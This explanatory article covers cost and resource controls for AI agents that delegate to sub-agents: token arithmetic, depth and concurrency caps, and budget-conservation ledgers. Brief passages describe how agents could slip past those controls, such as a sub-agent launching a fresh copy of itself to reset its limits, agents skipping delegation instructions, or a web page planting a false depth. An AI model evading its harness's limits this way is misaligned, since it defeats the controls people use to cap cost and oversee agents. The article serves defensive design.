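# Resource limits and approval gates for AI agents that delegate tasks to other agents

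## How agents delegate, and how the costs add up

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to read files, run commands or search the web until it has an answer. Many agents can also start other agents and hand them parts of the work, so one request from a user can set off thousands of paid model calls. Resource limits cap this, for instance with a maximum number of agents or a maximum spend. Approval gates pause the work until a person, or a checker with the authority to decide, lets it continue.

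### One agent's loop

A language model only generates text from text. The software around it, called the harness, turns it into an agent. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's message into a prompt, which it sends to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing a directory. The harness runs any requested tool call, appends the output to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt again. The loop ends when a response contains no tool call.

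Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions* describes how Claude Code, the company's coding agent, fixes a failing test. The first request contains the instructions and the user's message, and the model responds with a call to read the test file. The second request adds that file, and the model asks to read the code under test. The third adds that code, and the model responds with an edit. The fourth adds the result of the edit, and the model responds with a command to run the tests. The fifth adds the test output, and the model writes a short summary. The fix takes five requests, each containing the entire conversation up to that point.

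A model can't open a file or start another agent by itself. It can only output a request, which the harness then carries out or refuses. To enforce a $20 limit, the harness has to refuse further calls once the agent reaches it, because an instruction in the prompt to stay under $20 is only more text for the model to process. Developers have to switch such limits on. Anthropic's toolkit for building agents sets no maximum on turns or cost by default, according to the company's *How the agent loop works*.

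### What each step costs

Model providers charge by the token, a chunk of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one. Input tokens (everything in the prompt) are cheaper than output tokens (everything the model writes, including its hidden reasoning) because the hardware can process a prompt in bulk but has to generate a response one token at a time. Anthropic puts the ratio of output to input prices at roughly five to one.

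Since the harness sends the whole history at every step, the total number of input tokens grows faster than the number of steps. If the first prompt has *s* tokens and each step adds *d* more, the harness sends *ns* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2 input tokens over *n* steps. The second term is quadratic, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples it.

Suppose an agent audits one source file for security problems. It starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and task, makes ten model calls, adds 3,000 tokens to its context between calls, and writes 500 tokens per call. These figures are assumed, but reasonable. Because each call resends the accumulated context, the ten calls send 335,000 input tokens in total, even though the context never holds more than about 47,000. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5, one of its stronger models, at $4 per million input tokens and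 $20 per million output tokens. Auditing the file therefore costs $1.44, of which $1.34 is for input and $0.10 for output.

Prompt caching cuts the total from $1.44 to 39 cents. When a request begins with exactly the same tokens as a recent one, the provider can reuse its earlier computation and charge less for that part. On Opus 5.5, writing a token to the cache for five minutes costs 1.25 times the input price, and reading it back costs a twentieth of the input price. The agent writes 47,000 tokens once (23.5 cents), reads 288,000 from the cache (5.8 cents) and pays the same 10 cents for output.

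Bolin notes that cache hits make the cost of running the model grow linearly rather than quadratically with session length. The customer's bill still has a quadratic term, because Anthropic charges for every cache read. Caching cuts that term to a twentieth of the price, but it becomes significant in very long sessions.

A cache can be reused only up to the first token that differs, so a change near the front of the prompt means that almost all of it must be processed again. A bug in Codex once caused cache misses because the harness listed some tools in an inconsistent order. Caches also expire, by default after five minutes for Claude Code users who pay by the token and after an hour for subscribers, so a slow approval can raise the cost of a job. If the auditing agent waits ten minutes for a person's approval before its tenth call, the harness must write 44,000 tokens to the cache again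 instead of reading them, which adds 21 cents to a 39-cent job.

### One delegation from start to finish

The harness treats starting a sub-agent as another tool call. The orchestrator, the agent that splits up the task, writes a description of the part it is delegating. The harness opens a fresh context containing that description, runs a new agent loop there, and returns the sub-agent's final message to the orchestrator as a tool result.

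Anthropic's *Explore the context window* simulates one such delegation with illustrative token counts. A user wants a sub-agent to research how some software handles session timeouts. The orchestrator uses 80 tokens to call the sub-agent, whose context opens with 3,670 tokens of instructions, project notes and tool information, followed by a 120-token task. The sub-agent then reads three sets of files, 6,100 tokens in all, and sends back a 420-token summary. The call and summary add 500 tokens to the orchestrator's context, instead of the 6,100 tokens in the files.

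That saving is smaller than it looks because the sub-agent had to load its own instructions first. At Opus 5.5 prices, this set-up costs about 2 cents, while keeping 5,600 tokens out of the main context saves about a tenth of a cent on each later call. The orchestrator would need to make at least 17 more calls to recover the set-up cost. Anthropic's own advice describes a sub-agent as mere overhead for a small job.

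*SearchSwarm* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that do long research tasks on the web, describes the same process formally. The orchestrator writes a brief *b*, the sub-agent's whole run depends on *b* alone, and the orchestrator sees only the resulting report *r*. The study found that when the brief held only a simple instruction, sub-agents tended to search aimlessly or re-investigate facts the orchestrator had already confirmed. A bad brief therefore wastes money as well as lowering quality, and the orchestrator may not be able to tell from the report that anything went wrong. Claude Code's one exception to the fresh start is what Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* calls a fork, a sub-agent that begins with a copy of the conversation so far.

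### The 40-file audit

Suppose a user asks for an audit of 40 files, with a $20 ceiling on the whole job. The orchestrator starts one sub-agent per file, so its fan-out, the number of sub-agents it starts, is 40. The orchestrator and all the agents started on its behalf, directly or indirectly, form a delegation tree. The orchestrator is at depth 0 and the 40 sub-agents are at depth 1.

With the token counts assumed above and working caches, the cost depends heavily on the model. The first four columns of figures are Anthropic's list prices per million tokens, and the last two are calculated from them.

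| Model | Input | Output | Cache write (5 min) | Cache read | One file | 40 files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $10 | $0.20 | $0.73 | $29.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $5 | $0.20 | $0.39 | $15.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 | $2.50 | $0.10 | $0.20 | $7.85 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.125 | $0.01 | $0.01 | $0.45 |

The comparison is rough because different models would take different numbers of steps. The running example uses Opus 5.5, with the cost rounded up to 40 cents per sub-agent. That comes to $16 for all 40, which leaves $4 for the orchestrator and for anything that goes wrong.

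Without caching, the sub-agents would cost $57.60. If all 40 had to wait for an approval just before their last call, and their caches expired in the meantime, the delay would add about $8.45 and push the job past its ceiling. The number of steps affects the cost just as much. Course slides from UT Austin estimate that a code review uses 30,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. With one uncached call of that size per file, the audit would cost only $5.60.

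Sub-agents may also delegate. Anthropic allows this in Claude Code down to a depth limit, and every sub-agent's requests count toward the same usage limits as the main conversation. If each of the 40 auditors started five helpers at 40 cents apiece, a single user request would result in a tree of 241 agents, and the helpers alone would cost $80.

### Why developers delegate anyway

Agents delegate mainly to keep contexts separate. A sub-agent can read dozens of files without adding their text to the orchestrator's prompt, where it would take up space and raise the price of each later call. In the audit, a single Opus 5.5 agent working through all 40 files at the same pace would make 400 calls and end with about 1.2 million tokens in its context, more than the model's window of one million. If the window were big enough, the job would cost about $59, mostly for cache reads. In practice, a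 harness would summarise the history along the way. Doing so every 200,000 tokens would cut the cost to roughly $20, with some loss of detail. On these assumptions, 40 sub-agents cost no more than one agent, and probably a little less.

The other big attraction of delegation is speed. Sub-agents can run in parallel, so the job takes only as long as the slowest of them. If each file takes four minutes, 40 files take 160 minutes in sequence and about four minutes in parallel. The $16 is also spent in about four minutes, which leaves a person very little time to notice a mistake.

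Delegation has smaller benefits too. Developers can give a sub-agent fewer tools, a cheaper model or specialised instructions, and a reviewer that hasn't seen the earlier conversation won't inherit its assumptions. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* suggests delegating when a task means exploring ten or more files or has three or more independent parts, and the audit meets both conditions.

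Lan and colleagues trained a fairly small model to delegate, and its score on BrowseComp, a test of hard web searches, rose from 43.4 to 68.1. The 43.4 was the untrained model's score without any context management, so the gain can't all be credited to delegation.

The best-known figure for overall token use is from 2025, when Anthropic reported that its multi-agent research system used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat. The only comparable figure from 2026 is second-hand. Finout, a vendor of cost-management software, cites Anthropic's documentation for the claim that teams of agents use roughly seven times as many tokens as a standard session when the team members work in planning mode. These figures don't show that token use halved, because the first is relative to a chat and the second to a coding session, which is much larger. Neither figure compares the same job with and without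 delegation, which is what a developer deciding whether to delegate would want to know.

### What companies spend

For most companies these sums are still small. Mint reported in 2026 that overall AI spending by clients of Ramp, a corporate-card provider, had risen 13-fold in a year, according to Ramp's data. The median client was paying $11 per employee per month, while the top 1% averaged about $7,450. Uber said in April that it had used up its annual AI budget in four months. Anthropic puts the average cost of Claude Code in large organisations at around $13 per developer per active day, so a single $20 audit costs more than a developer's average day of Claude Code use.

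IT Brew's *A survival guide for your AI bills* cites later Ramp data showing that growth in business spending on AI slowed, mostly because competition had pushed prices down, even as token use kept rising.

Some companies have responded by capping spending per person. Uber now allows each employee $1,500 a month for each coding tool. Such a cap protects the company's budget but does little to control the cost of any one job, since it would permit either 75 audits at $20 each or a single runaway audit costing $1,500.

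### What a limit can decide

Delegation needs separate limits on the number of agents and on spending. A cap of 40 agents would limit the size of the tree, holding the audit to one sub-agent per file, but those 40 could cost 45 cents or $29 depending on the model, and a single agent stuck in a loop can spend $20 on its own. Limiting the job's total cost requires a ceiling in dollars or tokens that covers the whole tree, whatever its shape.

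Neither number helps decide whether anyone should do the work at all. An audit on the cheapest model might cost 45 cents and still open files containing customers' passwords, or send its findings to somebody outside the company. If the harness checks only price, it will allow that audit.

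## Limits on depth and on the number of agents

Caps on depth and on the number of agents are the simplest limits on delegation, because the harness only has to count. Codex and Claude Code both enable them by default, although Anthropic's toolkit sets no default cost limit.

### The depth counter

The harness records the depth of every agent it starts, with the first agent at depth 0. When an agent requests a sub-agent, the harness looks up the requesting agent's depth, *k*, and compares it with the limit, *d*. If *k* is less than *d*, the harness starts the sub-agent and records its depth as *k* + 1, but if *k* equals *d*, it refuses the request.

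In Codex, the depth limit defaults to 1, according to OpenAI's *Subagents*, so the orchestrator can start sub-agents but they can't start their own. Codex's developers hard-coded the limit until a code change, *Add configurable agent spawn depth*, let users choose it. Users can't set it below 1, so this setting can't turn delegation off. Anthropic allows three layers of sub-agents in Claude Code by default. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, allows five, according to its *Nested sub-agents and authentication*.

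A harness can enforce the limit by withholding the tool that starts agents, or by returning an error when an agent tries to use it. Withholding the tool is usually cheaper, because the sub-agent does the work itself without first making a call that fails. Claude Code withholds the tool from every sub-agent except a fork, which keeps the tool but gets an error if it tries to use it. Anthropic doesn't explain the exception, but it is probably there because removing the tool would change the start of the fork's prompt and prevent the fork from reusing its parent's cache. For a 200,000-token conversation on Opus 5.5, writing the cache again instead of reading it would cost an extra 96 cents.

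OpenClaw also withholds the tool at the limit. Its harness checks the current setting, not the one in force when the agent started, so an operator who lowers the limit during a run takes the tool away from agents already working.

A model can't reliably keep track of its own depth. A sub-agent starts with a fresh context, so it would know its depth only if its parent had written the number into the brief. The parent might omit the number or get it wrong, and a web page the sub-agent reads might contain a false one. Even a correct number would help only if the model obeyed the instruction about when to stop delegating. *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* (Tuggle and Chan, 2026) warns that a model under context pressure will skip an instruction to double-check its findings. It could skip an instruction not to delegate for the same reason. OpenClaw's software records which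 session started each sub-agent and doesn't accept that information as a tool argument, so a model can't misreport its parent.

### How quickly a tree grows

Suppose every agent above the bottom level starts *b* sub-agents. There is one agent at depth 0, *b* at depth 1, *b*² at depth 2, and so on, which makes the total

*N* = 1 + *b* + *b*² + … + *b*^*d*.

Multiplying this sum by *b* moves every term up one place. Subtracting the original sum then cancels everything except the two ends, leaving *bN* − *N* = *b*^(*d*+1) − 1. Therefore

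*N* = (*b*^(*d*+1) − 1)/(*b* − 1).

The formula applies only when *b* is greater than 1. If each agent starts only one other, the tree is a chain of *d* + 1 agents. The table below uses a fan-out of five and the running example's cost of 40 cents per agent.

| Depth limit | Agents in the full tree | Cost at 40 cents each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | $2.40 |
| 2 | 31 | $12.40 |
| 3 | 156 | $62.40 |
| 4 | 781 | $312.40 |
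| 5 | 3,906 | $1,562.40 |

With a depth limit of 5, the last level holds 3,125 of the 3,906 agents, so lowering the limit by one removes four-fifths of the tree. The audit's $20 ceiling would pay for 50 agents, enough for the full tree at depth 2 but less than a third of the tree at depth 3.

A broadly worded instruction can push a tree of agents towards its maximum size. If a user asks for one agent per part of the job and the sub-agents receive the same instruction, each may split its part among more agents. OpenAI gives this repeated splitting as a reason to leave Codex's depth limit at 1.

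A low depth limit doesn't restrict how many subagents each agent can start, though. The 40-file audit never goes deeper than depth 1, but it uses 41 agents, more than the 31 in a tree two levels deep with a fan-out of five. An audit of 1,000 files would still be at depth 1.

### What each cap counts

Besides limiting depth, a harness can cap how many children each agent has, how many agents run at once, and how many it starts in total. The table gives the default settings, with Codex's as of mid-2026. A dash means the documentation lists no such limit. A workflow (last row) is a script that Claude writes for a task, and the script itself starts the sub-agents.

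| Product | Depth | Active children per agent | Running at once | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 1 | – | 6 open threads | – |
| OpenClaw | 5 | 5 | 8 per spawning agent | – |
| Claude Code sub-agents | 3 | – | 20 per session | none |
| Claude Code workflows | – | – | 16 per run | 1,000 per run |

OpenClaw's limit of 8 allows far more sub-agents than Claude Code's limit of 20, because Claude Code counts all the sub-agents in a session together, while OpenClaw gives each nested orchestrator its own allowance. If every agent down to depth 4 had 5 active children, OpenClaw's documented rules would permit 3,905 sub-agents at once. The limit of 8 would never take effect, because an agent would always reach the limit of 5 active children first.

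OpenAI offers fewer settings to developers who build agents on its servers. OpenAI's *Agents* lists two for multi-agent work, an on/off switch and a maximum number of concurrent sub-agents. *The Responses API Multi-Agent Beta* (Vaughan, 2026), a third-party guide, reports that in a related OpenAI service this maximum defaults to three and applies across the whole tree of agents. Neither setting limits depth or the total number of agents.

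Caps matter more when the user hasn't asked for delegation. In mid-2026, Codex started sub-agents only on explicit request. OpenAI's ChatGPT now has an Ultra setting that lets it delegate suitable work without being asked, though users still have to ask at other settings.

Products also differ in how they handle agents that would exceed a concurrency cap. When 20 sub-agents are running, Claude Code rejects the next one and returns an error with an instruction not to retry. If the orchestrator in the audit tried to start all 40 at once, 20 would fail, and it would have to start them later itself. Tuggle and Chan point out that when the model orchestrates, nothing guarantees that it delegates every piece. A workflow queues the excess agents and starts them as slots become free, so the script processes all 40 files.

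Queuing would be risky for nested sub-agents. If 20 sub-agents filled every slot and each waited for a helper, no helper could ever start. A workflow avoids this when its script starts all the agents directly, because no agent is then waiting for a helper.

The limit of 20 has several exceptions. A fork that the user starts by hand takes a slot, but the harness never blocks it. Resuming a finished sub-agent also takes a slot without a check, so the total can exceed 20. The limit doesn't apply in sessions using ultracode, a setting that makes Claude plan a workflow for every substantial task.

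### Replacing finished agents

A cap on active agents limits how many run at the same time but not the total, because the harness can start a new agent whenever one finishes. With *c* slots and jobs that take *t* minutes, an orchestrator can run *cT*/*t* agents in *T* minutes. If each job takes four minutes, five slots allow 75 agents an hour, and Claude Code's 20 slots allow 300. Anthropic places no limit on the total over a Claude Code session.

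A cap on how many sub-agents run at once limits the rate of spending, provided that agents keep to a typical pace. At 40 cents for four minutes' work, each sub-agent costs 10 cents a minute, so all 40 auditors running together would cost $4 a minute. A cap of 20 halves that to $2 and makes the audit take about eight minutes. Six at a time, the default in Codex, would cost 60 cents a minute and take about 28 minutes. The total is $16 in every case, but a person watching the slower run has much more time to stop it.

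An experimental tool in Codex shows the effect of the missing limit on the total number of agents. It reads a spreadsheet file and starts one sub-agent for each row. A file with 40 rows produces the $16 audit described earlier. A file with 4,000 rows would produce a $1,600 audit that ran for about 44 hours, yet no more than six agents would be open at once, well within the concurrency cap.

Workflows cap the total number of agents, but the cap applies to each run. According to Anthropic, one request in an ultracode session can lead to several workflows in a row, such as one to understand the code, one to change it and one to check the result. Together, those three could start up to 3,000 agents.

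Relaunching a workflow can also repeat work that has already finished. If an agent fails, the relaunched run repeats that agent and every later one in the script, even those that succeeded. For example, if the third of 40 auditors fails and the other 39 finish, relaunching would run the failed auditor and the 37 after it again, for another $15.20.

Anthropic also has softer limits. A size guideline sets a target for the number of agents Claude uses when it writes a workflow, but a prompt that calls for more overrides it. A warning normally appears when a run schedules more than 25 agents or is projected to use more than 1.5 million tokens in total. The 40-file audit would trigger that warning but keep running.

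A script makes it easier to work out the number of agents in advance. Tuggle and Chan use a workflow to check ten claims in a draft letter to investors. One agent extracts the claims, ten check one claim each, a separate agent tries to refute each confirmed claim, and one writes the report. That is 12 agents plus one for each confirmed claim, so at most 22. A user who sees the plan can work out this maximum before approving the launch. Tuggle and Chan's run took two and a half minutes and cost $3.29.

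### What a single agent can cost

None of these caps limits what one agent spends. With the token counts and cached prices from the running example, an auditor costs 39 cents if it makes ten calls and $5.89 if it makes 100. An auditor at depth 1, with no other sub-agents in the tree, would spend the whole $20 after about 215 calls.

A single agent in the count can also represent several attempts. If a workflow agent's output stops arriving for long enough, the harness restarts the agent from the same prompt, up to five times. Each new attempt starts without the earlier transcript, and the tokens from every attempt are still billed.

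Claude Code can limit the number of turns a sub-agent takes, which addresses the problem more directly. But when a sub-agent reaches that limit, the harness returns its partial work, and the orchestrator can resume the sub-agent. The resumed sub-agent keeps its identity and full history, so it doesn't count as a new agent, and each further call starts from a long context. To stop an orchestrator from resuming the same sub-agent repeatedly, a harness would have to count turns or spending across all of that sub-agent's runs.

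### Circular delegation

A depth limit stops agents from passing the same task back and forth indefinitely. Suppose a coding agent gives a failing test to a testing agent, which decides that the fault is in the code and gives the test to a new coding agent. Each hand-off starts an agent one level further down, so the exchange ends when it reaches the limit. With three layers and 40 cents per agent, the exchange would cost about $1.20, as long as each agent starts no more than one other.

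A harness could stop the chain sooner by recording each agent's ancestors and refusing to start a new agent whose type and task match those of an ancestor. Repeated tasks are hard to detect, because each parent writes its own brief and may describe the same problem in different words.

A depth limit won't stop existing agents from messaging each other in a loop. In Claude Code, a sub-agent with the right tool can resume a finished one by sending it a message. This starts no new agent and adds no depth, so two agents could in principle keep resuming each other without reaching a limit on either. A limit on resumptions or a ceiling on cost would stop them.

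### Instructions passed down through several agents

Another argument for shallow trees is that instructions degrade each time one agent passes them to another. This is plausible in Claude Code, where each sub-agent normally works from its parent's brief, so one at depth 2 gets a summary of a summary. If the user says to skip a certain folder and the first brief leaves that out, agents further down can't recover the instruction from their briefs.

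If each brief had an independent 95% chance of preserving the instruction, the instruction would reach 95% of agents at depth 1, 86% at depth 3 and 77% at depth 5. The 95% is an assumption, since Anthropic describes how the hand-off works but doesn't measure what is lost in it. Lan and colleagues saw aimless searching after thin briefs, which shows why a lost detail matters but not how quickly details disappear over successive hand-offs.

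Users can also avoid this loss for rules they know in advance. Claude Code loads a project's instruction files directly into most sub-agents, whatever their depth, so those rules don't depend on a summary. The built-in agents for exploring and planning skip these files to save money. When Claude Code runs without a person present, a developer can also add a fixed text to the instructions of every sub-agent, including nested ones but not forks. The argument about degradation is therefore strongest for requests that exist only in the conversation.

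Results can also lose detail as agents pass them up. In OpenClaw, each parent combines its children's results before reporting to its own parent, and no agent sees reports from further down. A finding from depth 5 is therefore rewritten four times before it reaches the main agent. If an auditor at that depth mentions a serious flaw only in a subordinate clause, any of the four agents in between could leave it out.

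### A yes/no limit on delegation

Security engineers were debating depth limits in the 1990s, when a working group designed SPKI, a system of digital certificates that grant permissions to holders of cryptographic keys. The group had to decide whether and how to control holders passing their permissions on to others. *SPKI Certificate Theory* (Ellison, 1999) records arguments for no control, for a yes-or-no setting on whether a holder could pass a permission on, and for a maximum number of steps.

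The argument for not controlling delegation was that a ban would be easy to evade. Someone who couldn't delegate a permission could lend out their key, or set up a service that used the key on other people's behalf, so a ban might just encourage unsafe habits.

The argument for a yes/no control was that an issuer sometimes needs to forbid further delegation. Ellison's example is the US Commerce Department letting manufacturers declare their own cryptographic software exportable. The department would want a direct legal agreement with each manufacturer, so it wouldn't let a manufacturer pass the permission on.

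The original design used a number to limit the depth of delegation. The group replaced it with a yes-or-no setting for whether a permission could be delegated further. Nobody could predict the right depth, and a user could always need one more level, for example to create a temporary key for a laptop. Ellison adds that a depth limit controls the spread of permissions only loosely when the width of the delegation tree has no limit.

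The argument about evasion largely applies to agents too. A sub-agent without the tool for starting agents may still be able to run commands, and could use one to try to launch a separate copy of the agent program. Unless the harness blocks this or tracks where the new process came from, the copy would begin at depth 0 with a fresh set of limits.

Predicting the right depth is less of a problem for agents than for certificate holders. A certificate holder who needs one more level than the limit allows cannot proceed, but a sub-agent at its limit can usually do the work itself, though more slowly and in a more crowded context. A low limit is therefore a reasonable default. The objection about width applies in full, because a depth limit of 1 allows an agent to create 1,000 sub-agents.

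Current products offer both numeric limits and control over which agents can delegate. Codex's default depth limit of 1 allows only the orchestrator to delegate. In Claude Code, a developer can set a numeric limit for the session and also remove the delegation tool from a particular sub-agent, such as a reviewer that should only read.

### Letting a resource limit control depth

Ethereum is a blockchain that runs programs, which can call other programs. Users pay for computation in units called gas, and each transaction has a fixed supply. Ethereum originally relied on a hard limit of 1,024 nested calls. Attackers could exploit this limit by starting a victim's program so close to it that the program's next call would fail.

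Under EIP-150, which Buterin (2016) proposed in *Gas cost changes for IO-heavy operations*, a program can pass on at most 63/64 of its remaining gas when it calls another. Ignoring the fee for the call, a program with 6.4 million gas can pass on 6.3 million, and the next can pass on about 6.2 million. With *G* gas at the start, a call at depth *k* receives at most *G*(63/64)^*k*, which halves about every 44 levels. Eventually too little gas remains for another call. Buterin put the practical limit at about 340 levels with the parameters of the time. According to an answer on Ethereum Stack Exchange, the old depth limit still exists but is practically unreachable.

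The rule means that nobody has to predict the right depth, but Buterin acknowledged that it would make the cost of a call harder for programmers to predict. Bitslog's *The Dark Side of Ethereum 1/64th CALL Gas Reduction* (2021) objects that he didn't try to measure how much harder. It also disputes the security benefit, because the compiler for Ethereum's main programming language already protected calls from the attack.

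The practical depth also rises with the supply of gas, but slowly. A formula in Ethereum Improvement Proposals' *EIP-7686* puts it at about 537 levels for a supply of 30 million and about 907 for 10 billion, not far below the old hard limit. MegaETH's *Gas Forwarding* describes a network designed for supplies that large, where a program can pass on only 98% of its gas. By the same reasoning, this restriction would reduce the depth to about 719.

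Ethereum's fraction would make almost no difference to agents, because their trees are so shallow. A sub-agent at depth 5 could still receive 92% of the original amount. A harness could shrink budgets much faster with depth, but Ethereum's single gas supply for all the calls in a transaction is a more useful feature for agents. Gas that one call uses is no longer available to the next, so the supply limits width as well as depth.

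A spending limit can also cap the number of agents in a delegation tree, because every sub-agent costs something to start, about 2 cents in Anthropic's simulated example. If the harness enforces a $20 ceiling on the whole tree, the tree can't have more than about 1,000 such sub-agents, whatever its shape, and far fewer if they do any work.

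## One cost ceiling for the whole delegation tree

A cost ceiling for a whole delegation tree takes more work to enforce than a cap on depth, because many agents may be spending at once and each has data only on its own costs. The harness has to divide the money into shares that total no more than the ceiling and keep every agent within its share.

### Why a limit on each agent isn't enough

Suppose the harness in the 40-file audit lets every agent spend up to $1. If all 40 auditors get stuck in loops, they can spend $40 instead of the usual $16 without any exceeding its limit. If each auditor can also start five helpers with $1 limits, the tree can grow to 241 agents, which can spend $241 in total. Individual limits hold the total to $20 only if they add up to $20 or less.

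*AIP* (2026), a proposed protocol for proving what one agent has authorised another to do, by design leaves limits on total spending to whatever system runs the agents. An agent can give another a signed token with a budget of, say, 50 cents. That budget is a ceiling for one token, not a running balance, and the software that verifies the token doesn't track cumulative spending. An agent that issues 100 such tokens has therefore authorised $50.

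### The conservation rule

Give each agent a budget *B*, which has to pay for its own calls and for everything its descendants do. Let *c* be the agent's own cost, and let *B*₁ to *B*ₖ be the budgets of the sub-agents it starts. The conservation rule is

*c* + *B*₁ + *B*₂ + … + *B*ₖ ≤ *B*.

The first agent's budget is the ceiling for the whole delegation tree. Any money an agent allots to a sub-agent counts against its own budget immediately, even if the sub-agent never spends it.

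The proof that the ceiling holds works upwards from the bottom of the tree. Let *S* be the total that an agent and all its descendants spend. The claim is that *S* ≤ *B* for every agent. An agent with no sub-agents spends only *c*, and the rule gives *c* ≤ *B*. Now take an agent with sub-agents, and suppose the claim already holds for each of them, so that *S*₁ ≤ *B*₁ and so on. Then

*S* = *c* + *S*₁ + … + *S*ₖ ≤ *c* + *B*₁ + … + *B*ₖ ≤ *B*.

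The first inequality applies the claim to the sub-agents, and the second is the rule itself. Repeating this step level by level up to the first agent shows that its budget is the ceiling for the whole tree. The shape of the tree doesn't matter, so a $20 budget limits total spending to $20 with three agents or 3,000. The same argument works separately for tokens, tool calls or any other quantity that adds up.

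An agent's budget has to cover its own cost, *c*, as well as the budgets it gives its sub-agents. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026), a framework for putting resource limits on agents, requires the sub-agents' budgets to add up to no more than the parent's. It also requires total consumption to stay within the ceiling, but the rule for sub-agents' budgets doesn't guarantee this. If an agent can give away its whole budget and still spend that amount itself, every level of the tree can spend the full ceiling. A top agent and three layers of sub-agents could then spend $80 under a $20 ceiling.

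Talluri, Anne and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation*, include *c* in the rule they prove but leave it out of their worked example. In the example, an orchestrator with a budget of 30 rounds of the agent loop and 100 tool calls divides all of it among its three sub-agents. Under the full rule, the orchestrator therefore couldn't take any steps itself.

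### Checking before the run or during it

Talluri and colleagues apply the rule before the first model call. Their software takes the complete plan, with a budget for every agent, and adds up the budgets under each parent in one pass. If any sum is too large, it rejects the plan. Suppose a plan gives 40 auditors 55 cents each, or $22 in total. The early check rejects it at no cost. A harness that checks only as each agent starts would commit $19.80 to the first 36 auditors and then refuse the last four.

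An early check needs a complete plan, which a workflow script can provide if it fixes the number of agents in advance. An orchestrator that decides as it goes can't provide one, but the harness can apply the same rule whenever an agent requests another. Talluri and colleagues overstate how much their check differs from Agent Contracts when they say that Agent Contracts enforces conservation only after agents have consumed resources. In Ye and Tan's multi-agent experiment, the software checked the shares when the orchestrator handed them out.

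The proof behind the early check assumes that every tool call has a fixed cost, that every search of the code stops within a set depth, and that agents choose from a finite set of actions. The first assumption is unrealistic for language models, whose replies vary in length. When costs vary, Talluri and colleagues claim only that the expected cost stays within the budget, so individual runs may exceed it.

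They also sketch an upper bound on the chance of a large overrun. If an agent takes at most *n* steps of at most *M* tokens each, the chance of exceeding its budget by *t* tokens is at most exp(−2*t*²/(*nM*²)). With their figures of 50 steps and 6,000 tokens, the chance of using 200,000 tokens on a 100,000-token budget is at most about 1 in 67,000. For a 10% overrun, the bound is 89%, which is too high to be of much use.

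The proof also relies on a counter that keeps each agent within its own budget during the run. In the published pseudocode, the counter tests whether the agent has already reached its limit, not whether the next call would fit. An agent that has used 99,000 of its 100,000 tokens passes the test, and its next call might use another 47,000. A plan can therefore pass the early check and still go over budget. The evaluation hardly tested this, because its five multi-step jobs, run in a simulated environment, averaged about 6,000 tokens each, while the system's tightest preset gives a single agent 10,000.

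Ye and Tan's run-time approach assumes less about the plan. It needs a monitor outside the agent that observes every action, adds up the cost, and can stop the agent before the next action. Its guarantee is weaker, because a single expensive call can exceed the budget before the monitor registers its cost.

Even a machine-checked proof may not cover the whole tree. *L3M* (2026) describes a harness with such proofs about its delegation. The permissions proof covers every descendant of the first agent, but the budget proof covers only one batch of loans to sub-agents at a time.

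### The reservation ledger

During a run, the harness keeps a ledger. It reserves an amount before a sub-agent starts, then records the actual cost and releases the rest when the sub-agent finishes.

Suppose the orchestrator splits the 40 files into groups of 12, 12 and 16, and gives each group to a sub-agent that starts its own auditors. At 40 cents a file, the groups should cost $4.80, $4.80 and $6.40. The harness reserves $5, $5 and $7 for them and holds back $3. The first group's files are short, so its sub-agent spends only $3.20.

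| Step | Shared pool | Reserved | Spent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user sets the ceiling | $20.00 | $0.00 | $0.00 | $20.00 |
| The harness reserves $5, $5 and $7 | $3.00 | $17.00 | $0.00 | $20.00 |
| The first sub-agent finishes at $3.20 | $4.80 | $12.00 | $3.20 | $20.00 |

The unused $1.80 goes back to the pool, which now holds $4.80. The orchestrator can use it to top up a group that is running short or to do more work itself. If any row did not add up to $20, there would be an error in the harness's accounting.

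Ye and Tan recommend holding back 10–15% of the budget for coordination and surprises. At 15%, the reserve from a $20 ceiling is $3. Without a reserve, the sub-agents could spend the whole $20 before the orchestrator combines their 40 sets of findings.

The harness should release a sub-agent's leftover money only after the sub-agent and all of its descendants have finished. Otherwise, a descendant that is still running, such as an auditor, could spend money that the orchestrator has already given to another agent. If the orchestrator later resumes a finished sub-agent, the harness has to reserve money for it again.

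*Concordat* (2026), a toolkit for coordinating agents, shows how strictly the rule has to be applied. A sub-agent can't have an unlimited allowance for anything on which its parent has a limit. An early version accepted negative allowances, so a parent with $20 could give a sub-agent −$5 and end up with $25. The next version fixed this.

A harness can also charge each cost to the agent that incurred it and to every agent above it. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running agents, does this. Individual limits can then safely add up to more than the ceiling, as long as the harness reserves money from the first agent's balance before every call. But fast agents can use up money that slower ones need. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) ran four sub-agents at once on a shared pool of 5 cents. They stayed within the limit, spending 4 cents in total, but one made 11 calls and another made only two.

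### Why the cost comes too late

A harness can count the input tokens before it makes a call, at least approximately, but not the output tokens, because the length of the reply isn't known until the model finishes writing it. Ye and Tan note that even when a provider sends the reply piece by piece, the total usage generally arrives only at the end. Their monitor can therefore stop an agent between calls but not during one.

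In one of Ye and Tan's experiments, a researcher, an analyst and a report writer worked in sequence on each of 50 research topics, sharing up to 100,000 tokens per topic. The agents had limits on individual tools, such as six web searches for the researcher, and their prompts stated their budgets. Ye and Tan report no conservation violations in the 50 runs. Yet in one run, the monitor stopped an agent that had used 56,000 tokens on a budget of 40,000.

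Both statements are true because "zero violations" means that the shares never added up to more than the total. The software rejects any set of shares that exceeds the total, so 50 runs without a violation confirm only that it adds correctly. Agents can still overrun their shares, and this one did by 40%. If the other two agents had held the remaining 60,000 tokens and used them all, the run would have consumed 116,000.

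The experiment also compared these runs with 50 that had no limits. The variance in quality scores was 26.7 times higher without the limits, mostly because of one failed run. Excluding that run, it was 1.4 times higher.

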